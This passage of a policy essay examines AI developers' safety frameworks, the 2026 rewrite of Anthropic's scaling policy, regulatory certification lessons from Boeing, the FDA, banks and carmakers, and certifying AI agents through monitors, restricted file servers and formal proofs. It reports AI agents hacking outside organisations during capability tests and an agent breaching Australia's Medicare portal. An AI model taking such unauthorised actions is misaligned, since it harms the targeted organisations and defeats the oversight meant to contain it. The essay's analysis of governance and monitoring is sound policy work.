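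The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the requirement to pause training. The original policy had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company instead publishes regular reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments".

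Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, and promises to follow them if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

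Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change openly, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. The two positions are compatible, because a promise with an exit clause is weaker than it sounds and people who hear only the promise will rely on it too much.

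Karnofsky also described how a strict rule can distort the evidence. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgements. Still, an assessor who checks whether a developer acted on its test results should also check who decided what the results meant.

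Whether the rewrite had legal consequences depends on which document the law covers. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it leaves the detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which California can't enforce, so an audit against the compliance framework would probably find nothing wrong.

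ARI's claim therefore holds for Anthropic, based on the company's own evidence, though Anthropic disputes that the change made anyone less safe. Whether the claim holds for OpenAI depends on the interpretation of one sentence.

### Grades for promises

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI and two other companies failed. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth. A company can weaken its promises and climb the ranking if others do worse, so customers learn little from its position about whether it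 keeps its word.

Another study graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The researchers turned eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only about 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They did best on measures that help people trace AI-generated content, such as watermarking, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

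Those scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets zero, and there are decent security reasons for not disclosing it. The public therefore had no way to tell whether the 11 companies that scored zero had kept their promise.

### Rules that miss the danger

At least 12 companies had published or announced frontier AI frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. Bengio and colleagues find that many of these frameworks don't explicitly link a model's abilities to the harm they could cause. Even leading firms often lack a system for linking actual incidents to their safety documents. An analysis of 20 organisations found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

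A developer can't learn from its own accidents unless it connects them to the assumptions in its framework. Suppose the framework assumes that a test environment will contain any agent, and an agent gets out. Somebody has to trace the incident to that assumption, mark the assumption as false and reconsider every decision that relied on it. Otherwise, engineers may fix the specific flaw that let the agent out while the framework still treats containment as reliable. The next compliance audit will then show that everyone followed the framework, even though one of its assumptions is false.

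A developer can cause harm by keeping its promise to test its models for dangerous skills. Several incidents in 2026 happened during such tests. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyberattack skills, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test whose setup mistakenly gave it internet access. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

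Disclosure was sometimes slow. Anthropic announced its findings itself in July, but Google disclosed the May attacks only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

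An assessor looking into the Medicare case would need to know when OpenAI found out. If it was in June, someone withheld the news for three months. If it was in September, the monitoring missed a break-in at a government health agency for three months. Either would be a serious weakness, but neither would necessarily break a written rule. A developer could promise to report serious incidents to a regulator in California, do so on time, and leave a foreign government to find out by itself.

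### Delays that developers chose

There is also evidence that developers will accept delays for safety. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

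Anthropic went further on 30 November. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable.

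The delay may not slow dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone them by a median of two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay for superintelligence. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

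The delay has benefits beyond setting capabilities back a few days. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of model weights, the delay will be worth far more than the forecast suggests.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

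It's also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But they were joining a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a better example of a choice that hurt the company, because Amodei thinks it probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

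These points might reasonably lead a customer to trust a company more, but they are evidence about the judgement of the people in charge. The fourth premise concerns mechanisms that would still bind the company if those people changed their minds. Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic can end them at any time without breaking a rule.

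### The price of rewriting a rule

Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm compares the cost of following its plan with the penalty for ignoring it, leaves out the option that Anthropic took. Let *C* be the cost of complying with a rule, *P* the expected penalty for breaking it and *A* the cost of amending it. A developer that considers only money complies if

*C* < *P* and *C* < *A*

In the earlier example, holding back a dangerous model costs $50 million. Suppose a new law raises the expected penalty for releasing it in breach of the developer's own rule to $80 million, but rewriting that rule costs only $5 million in bad publicity and lost staff. The developer will rewrite the rule, and doubling the penalty wouldn't change that, because the developer never pays it. Penalties for breaking a published framework, like those in the state laws, therefore need to be paired with some limit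 on amendments. California requires a developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, which makes rewriting more embarrassing but still leaves the decision to the company.

A notice period would raise *A*. Suppose the $50 million is the cost of a four-month delay, at $12.5 million a month, while the developer builds the missing safeguards. If a weaker rule takes effect only six months after the developer announces it, waiting for it costs $75 million, which is more than building the safeguards would cost. With two months' notice, waiting costs $25 million, so rewriting the rule is cheaper again.

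A developer can get around any notice period by amending the rule before it needs the change. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced on, had not yet arisen, so it did amend its rule early. To prevent this workaround, someone outside the company would have to approve any change that weakens protection.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government set minimum standards for every developer's framework and never let the level of safety fall from one review to the next. Examiners would check both that a developer follows its framework and that the framework meets the minimum. This would stop developers from weakening their frameworks below the minimum, but a developer that had promised more could still fall back to it. Developers might also keep their best safeguards quiet, because demonstrating stronger measures may prompt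 the government to require them.

Rules that apply to all developers also make compliance cheaper. Much of the $50 million in the example would be business lost to rivals. If the rivals had to wait too, the loss might be only $10 million, and a modest penalty would be enough. This is the best answer to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, and the company largely agrees. Amodei wants binding rules for all frontier developers because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

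### People who can say no

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its rules. Anthropic prohibits retaliation for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 it announced more ways to report and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This protection offers less to an engineer who thinks a rule is bad, or that it was better before the company rewrote it. California's law is broader in one respect, since it protects certain employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. ARI would let a whistleblower's report trigger a special examination.

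Someone also needs the power to act on such a report. ARI wants each developer to name an officer responsible for carrying out its framework, but that officer will hesitate to stop a $50 million release if the chief executive can dismiss her for it. European data protection law bars companies from dismissing their data protection officers for doing their work, although those officers can only advise. An officer for frontier AI would need the same protection and the power to stop a release. She would also need a say over amendments to the framework, because otherwise the company could change the rules she enforces.

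Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, has some of this independence. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers help the trust find out about problems, but stopping a release would still depend on the directors it elects.

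The drawback of protecting officers is that the same protection covers one who is timid or wrong. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the officer a fixed term and letting the board overrule her in writing, with a copy to the regulator. The board could still release the model, but it couldn't later claim that nobody had objected.

### When rules go stale

Developers reply that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and Anthropic's log partly supports them. Its original policy required a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, which the company later found it could not reliably measure. By February 2026 it was also struggling to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and had to rely on more subjective judgement than it liked. A law that froze the 2023 policy would have preserved tests that no longer worked. Dean Ball, whose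 proposals for private governance also leave room for experiment, has defended SB 53 partly because it doesn't prescribe what a framework must contain.

But this argument justifies only some changes, such as replacing a broken test with a better one that serves the same aim. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because competitors might not pause, not because the pledge had become technically obsolete. The concern about competitors would have been just as good a reason in 2023. The decision may have been right for the world, as the company argues, but it removed a protection that outsiders had counted on.

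ARI's proposal handles the distinction fairly well in principle. It would let technical requirements loosen as safety research improves, provided the public ended up no less safe. In practice, somebody has to judge whether a new test protects people as well as the old one did, and the developer usually knows most about both. An outside reviewer could at least run both tests on the same models. If a model passes the new test but fails the old one, the developer should have to explain why that model is safe.

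A certificate can also leave the developer free to amend its framework. The assessor could name the version she examined, and the certificate could lapse as soon as the developer weakened the framework, until she had examined the new version. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, most of them with small changes, so the assessor would need a quick way to approve harmless edits.

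## Regulators that certified the organisation

An assessor who has to approve every change to a company's rules will struggle to keep up. Regulators of aircraft, medical software, loan books and cars have had the same trouble, because all of these can change faster than officials can examine them. Regulators in each field therefore tried approving the company's own process for controlling risk and letting the company do some of the checks that officials would otherwise have done. Brundage and colleagues call the record of companies "grading their own homework" checkered. In these four industries, the results depended heavily on what the regulator kept checking itself.

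### Boeing employees who act for the government

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design and then each finished aircraft before the aircraft can carry passengers. The agency has delegated parts of this work since the 1920s. Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, it approves a company instead of individual engineers. The company sets up a unit of its own employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. To qualify, the company needs enough experienced staff, an approved manual of procedures and protection against interference with the unit's work.

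Boeing has held this authorisation since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's review for Congress, reports that Boeing's unit had more than 1,000 members at the time. While performing a delegated task, an engineer in the unit legally represents the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, though Boeing pays her salary.

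The FAA kept the final decision on each design and could choose which parts to review itself, but it stopped examining much of the detail. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. This is a version of the first premise of the argument for substitution, that outsiders can't observe enough, although the FAA's obstacle was mainly money.

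Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, while letting it rely on a single sensor. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international team of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether it was safe.

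Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. The delegation system relied on Boeing to volunteer information when doing so could be most expensive. Boeing's case therefore did not meet the fourth premise, that oversight keeps binding its owner when compliance is costly.

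### A safety system that employees couldn't describe

After the crashes Boeing expanded its safety management system, the company-wide arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. In 2009 it had told the FAA that it expected such systems to bring only small safety benefits. In 2020 the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business as meeting the intent of FAA rules. This acceptance came close to certifying Boeing on its oversight processes, although its aircraft still needed approval.

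The expert panel spent a year examining that system and the delegated unit. It read more than 4,000 pages of documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Boeing's documented procedures matched the American and international frameworks. But many employees couldn't explain what the system was for, and the panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with the requirements. In the accountants' terms, the design looked reasonable but the system wasn't operating effectively.

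Several of the FAA panel's findings would have been hard to make from documents alone:

- A manager who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's safety report.
- Staff doubted that the official reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically.
- Boeing moved the unit's engineers to new supervisors to protect their independence, but some still reported to their old ones because the change existed only "on paper".
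- Boeing counted how many people finished its safety training and didn't measure whether they had learned anything.
- When the panel asked for figures on whether reforms to the unit had worked, Boeing supplied none.

Product safety also made up only about 4 per cent of Boeing executives' 2022 annual bonus award. Independence from Boeing didn't always protect overseers' decisions, since the panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule the FAA's own oversight team without consulting it.

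The panel's methods were mostly qualitative, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Congress hadn't asked it to investigate accidents, so its report can't establish that these weaknesses caused one. But in January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts that held it, and nobody had put them back. The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system more than three years earlier.

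The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), but it didn't end the delegation to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. It had taken back the power to issue the certificate that each finished aircraft needs, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors.

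Under that arrangement, Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors see aircraft from the same production lines, so the FAA can also compare how many defects each group finds. If Boeing's staff consistently find fewer, the FAA has a reason to ask why. This resembles the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors, except that Boeing knows which weeks the FAA inspects.

### The FDA's nine volunteers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, which suits a hip implant better than an app that its developer updates every few weeks. In July 2017 it therefore launched a pilot called Pre-Cert, which RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes as a way to approve products based on how much regulators trust the manufacturer. The pilot came closer to substitution than Boeing's delegation did.

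The developer would first undergo an Excellence Appraisal. The FDA's working plan listed five things to appraise: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Appraisers looked for measurable indicators of each, such as how a company tracks complaints and how quickly it fixes the faults behind them. The FDA would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) explains. Any review would be shorter than usual. In return for fewer product checks, the developer would need good processes and would keep collecting data on how the product performed with real patients after launch.

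The FDA tested an approach based on appraising the company, but every real product still went through the normal review. It first tried the approach on old applications it had already reviewed. For new ones, it prepared mock applications based on the appraisal and compared them with the normal review.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that, for the old applications, reviewers could work with either a short statement that a company had passed, which they would accept without further questions, or a full report, which they could examine in depth. Summaries of intermediate length worked worst and raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal themselves. Readers of a certificate apparently have to either trust the assessor or see the evidence.

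The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and gave mainly legal reasons. Federal law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more people or companies for identical information, and the pilot had only nine participants. The agency could formally apply the approach only through its route for new kinds of device, which left few products to test. Any conditions it set for an appraised company's product would also have covered similar products from companies it had never appraised. The agency also couldn't require participants to supply more information than existing law demanded. The FDA concluded that the approach wasn't practical without new legislation, as at least one expert had warned it early on.

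These obstacles don't show that appraising developers is a bad idea. Another of the FDA's difficulties is more worrying for AI certification. The nine participating companies volunteered a lot of information, but it varied so much between them that the agency struggled to develop consistent, repeatable methods. The companies were willing and the agency had no commercial reason to please them, yet there was still some doubt about the third premise, that an assessor can judge a developer's oversight processes.

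The pilot provided almost no evidence on the second premise, that better oversight goes with better conduct. The FDA compared its appraisals with its own usual reviews, not with what happened to patients. Even if the two had always agreed, both might have missed the same dangerous product. The volunteers were also probably better run than the average developer, a problem that studies of management standards share.

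### Approving the next version in advance

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for a narrower arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the product in the normal way, along with a plan that describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test each one, and what could go wrong. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued detailed guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

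Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a test set. The company can immediately release any version that does, but it generally has to go back to the FDA if it wants to lower the pass mark to 85 per cent.

The plan therefore prevents the earlier problem of a developer weakening a rule instead of complying with it. It also relies on the company's process to make changes, but keeps a product test for every change.

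A pass mark needs careful drafting, though. Say a new version really finds only 88 per cent of strokes, and the test set contains 500 of them. It will still score 90 per cent or more about one time in ten, by luck. If the company tries ten such versions, each on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent:

1 − 0.906¹⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the plan should also limit the number of attempts or require the company to report its failures. A bigger limitation is that a plan covers only changes somebody foresaw. A developer can specify what a stroke detector should do after retraining, but a new general-purpose model may have abilities nobody thought to test for.

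### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking is a revealing case because regulators could count the results. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, set the requirement at 8 per cent for most company loans, however risky the borrower. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year. A formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement, so a lower estimate saved the bank money.

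Supervisors approved each model before a bank could use it to set capital. The bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, it had to check the model every year and adjust it if its predictions were inconsistent with actual defaults. On paper this was a good oversight process that included a check on results, but supervisors gave up a capital charge that didn't depend on the bank's opinion.

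Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared predictions with defaults at the 45 German banks that took up the option. Banks moved their loans to the new system gradually as supervisors approved their models. In the meantime they also reported predictions for loans still under the old system, where the prediction had no effect on capital. The percentages of borrowers predicted to default, and of those that did, were:

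| Year | Predicted, capital set by model | Actual | Predicted, capital set by old method | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53 | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| 2009 | 1.93 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| 2010 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 1.73 |
| 2011 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 1.88 |
| 2012 | 1.60 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 1.93 |

Over the five years, banks predicted a default rate of 1.76 per cent for loans whose capital requirements depended on the prediction, and 2.59 per cent defaulted. They slightly overestimated defaults on the other loans. A recession can't easily explain the underestimate for the first group, because it appeared in both good years and bad.

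The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, one under each system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year, and the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

Banks underestimated default rates most where doing so reduced their capital requirements most. Because of the formula's shape, slightly lowering a very low estimate cuts the requirement a lot. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06 per cent and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent, almost nine times as high. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same borrower. A rough calculation suggests that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed about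 €80.3 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans instead of €45.6 billion.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud. Part of the gap could come from a winner's curse, in which the bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower offers the best terms and makes the loan. But banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher. That evidence covers only a small part of the sample, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from other records.

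### Why the supervisors missed it

The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. Their only fault was that the default rates they predicted were too low. A supervisor who tested only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have been satisfied.

Much of the error also came from loans made after the new rules began. In 2009, predictions were too low for loans made in the first year under the rules, by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made the year before. Supervisors had approved the models using data from a time when a low prediction did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. An AI developer's monitor could pose the same problem. If an assessor tests it on logs from before a certificate depended on the results, the developer may later use whatever discretion it has, such as deciding which alerts count as genuine,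 to make the figures look better.

Supervisors also checked hundreds of models one at a time, which makes such errors hard to see. Suppose one model covers 500 borrowers and predicts the study's average default rate of 1.76 per cent, when the true rate is 2.59 per cent. It predicts about nine defaults a year, but the average will be 13. Even if the model were accurate, years with 13 defaults would be fairly common. A supervisor who wants to reject no more than one accurate model in 20 can reject this one only after a year with at least 15 defaults, and the chance of that in any one year is only about a third. Across all 238,000 yearly loan records in the study, by contrast, the models predicted about 4,200 defaults and about 6,200 occurred, a difference too large to be due to chance.

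The central bank's credit register contained both the predictions and the defaults. The regulator could therefore observe results, contrary to the first premise, but its approval process still let banks understate their risk for years. A regulator of AI developers might likewise learn more by pooling incident records from every developer than by judging each developer's monitor separately.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed corrections in 2017. One sets a minimum for the default estimates a bank may use. Another, the output floor, will eventually prevent a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, on which the capital requirement is based, below 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure. If the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's models imply €50 million, the bank will need €72.5 million. The European Union began phasing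 in the floor in January 2025 and will complete it in 2030. Banks can still use approved models, but a model that is too optimistic will reduce their capital requirement by less.

### Cars need two approvals

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Two United Nations rules in force since January 2021 added a step for cybersecurity and software updates. The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its management system. The authority then examines the vehicle type, including its risk assessment and test results, and refuses approval if the vehicle is insecure, even if the management system is excellent.

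The cybersecurity rule has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan there that year because its older design didn't comply. Manufacturers must also report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks they have detected and whether their defences still work.

A UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

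The parts are meant to serve as checks on one another. Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that a car detects cyclists at dusk from 50 metres away, based on 100,000 simulated encounters and 200 on a test track. The authority can ask whether the simulation is realistic enough to count as evidence, and the audit covers who is responsible for updating the claim. If cars on the road then have several near misses with cyclists at dusk, the claim is probably wrong and the manufacturer has to revisit it. The cars must also record safety data, so investigators don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what happened.

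The rules lean quite heavily on process. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Fixed tests would cover only a tiny part of what a car meets on the road, and a manufacturer could design cars to pass them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. But a flexible safety case leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, so two national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

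The rules have two versions because some countries don't approve vehicles before sale. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that do, and the other version is a technical standard that countries such as the US can write into their own law. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the American representative said in January that her government intended to publish the draft for public comment, and the Chinese representative described national rules with more detailed provisions.

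UN News expected the rules to come into force about a month after adoption. However, the treaty behind the regulation gives governments six months to object, so the first approvals may not come until 2027. In September 2026 the forum's experts were still revising the guidance on applying the rules. There is therefore no record yet of how well the combination works. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

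### How quickly results changed the certificate

On paper, all of these schemes included some way of learning from results. They differed in whether, and how soon, anyone had to act on the findings.

| What the regulator approved | Checks on the product that remained | Did results in use change the approval? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit of delegated employees | FAA's final decision on each design | Yes, the FAA grounded the MAX and took back some powers | Grounding after four and a half months and a second crash |
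| Boeing's safety management system | Normal approval of aircraft | The expert panel recommended changes; the FAA agreed | More than three years after acceptance |
| Developers in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot | Full review of every product | Never tested | No products sold on the strength of an appraisal |
| A medical device and a plan for changing it | A test with a pass mark for each change | A version that fails can't use the plan | Before release |
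| Banks' risk models | Yearly comparison with defaults, by the bank | Too little to correct the bias | EU limit on savings from 2025 |
| Carmakers' cybersecurity management | Approval of each vehicle type | The authority can withdraw the certificate | Reports at least once a year |
| Automated-driving systems | Safety case and tests | The rules require monitoring after approval | No record yet |

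Boeing's case shows that information alone isn't enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other countries had done so.

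In banking, the regulator had the information for much longer. By the end of 2009, the credit register already contained the first year of excess defaults. Five years later, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2014), an early version of the study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, presented the problem to regulators. The EU's floor came about a decade after that. Banks' duty to correct their own models could have worked much sooner, but it left the decision to the companies that benefited from the error.

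How quickly a regulator finds a problem also depends on which results it watches. At the American death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would have about one death every two years, so a regulator that waited for deaths would learn almost nothing. Serious near misses are more frequent. If the safety case allows one per million miles but the true rate is two, the regulator should expect about 25 in three months instead of about 12. If it investigated whenever the three-month count reached 20, it would catch the problem about 87 per cent of the time, with only about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm if the safety case was right.

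Three months is slow for an AI model that its developer may replace within six months, though it is quick for a car that will stay on the road for 15 years. A certificate reviewed once a year could remain in force while one model causes harm and its successor goes on sale. Under the FDA's approved change plans, developers avoid that delay by testing each version before release, but they test only for the dangers they foresaw when they wrote the plan.

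## Certifying an AI system by the oversight built around it

Regulators of aircraft, loans and medical software mostly relied on a company's staff and procedures. An assessor of AI could ask more narrowly whether monitoring, limited permissions and a means of shutdown make a particular agent safe to use. Much of that oversight is software, so the assessor can examine it more closely than anyone could examine Boeing's safety culture.

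Suppose the software-writing agent must not open other people's files. The developer could enforce this with a file server that refuses any file not on the list for the agent's task, whatever password the agent presents. Or it could leave every file accessible to the agent and have a monitor look for forbidden access. If the server works, the agent can't break the rule, and an assessor who has checked the server doesn't need to watch the agent. A monitor still leaves the agent able to break the rule, so the harm depends on how often the monitor detects violations and how fast somebody responds.

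Certifying the server can therefore replace evidence about the agent's behaviour, even without a statistical link between good oversight and good conduct. But it does so only for the property the server enforces. The agent may still delete files on its list, write bad code in them or leak their contents.

### What a proof covers

To rely on the server, an assessor has to know that it refuses every forbidden request. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible requests of just 100 bytes, far too many to test. A mathematical proof can cover every request at once, but such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

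AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared code that programmers use to build other software. Claude started from existing tests that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs, and turned them into exact statements, for example that a test program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In some cases it first had to fix a bug that made the statement false. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which may be why years of testing had missed it.

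A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude or read 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker, a small, verified piece of code, rejects invalid proofs. A regulator or a rival can run the same check and get the same answer, so an assessor who lied about a proof would be much easier to expose than one who lied about last spring's alerts.

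The guarantees are narrow, though. They cover single-threaded programs for one family of chips, RISC-V, running in a simplified model of Linux, and they hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. The libraries are also ordinary software, not systems for confining AI agents, so the project mainly shows that proofs on this scale have become practical.

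Somebody also has to specify what the software should do before anyone can prove that it does so, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*. It is much harder to define exactly what counts as misleading a user, or most other things people care about in an agent, than to state that a server returns only the files on a list. Metz adds that verified software may still behave in unexpected ways that let hackers in, because its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

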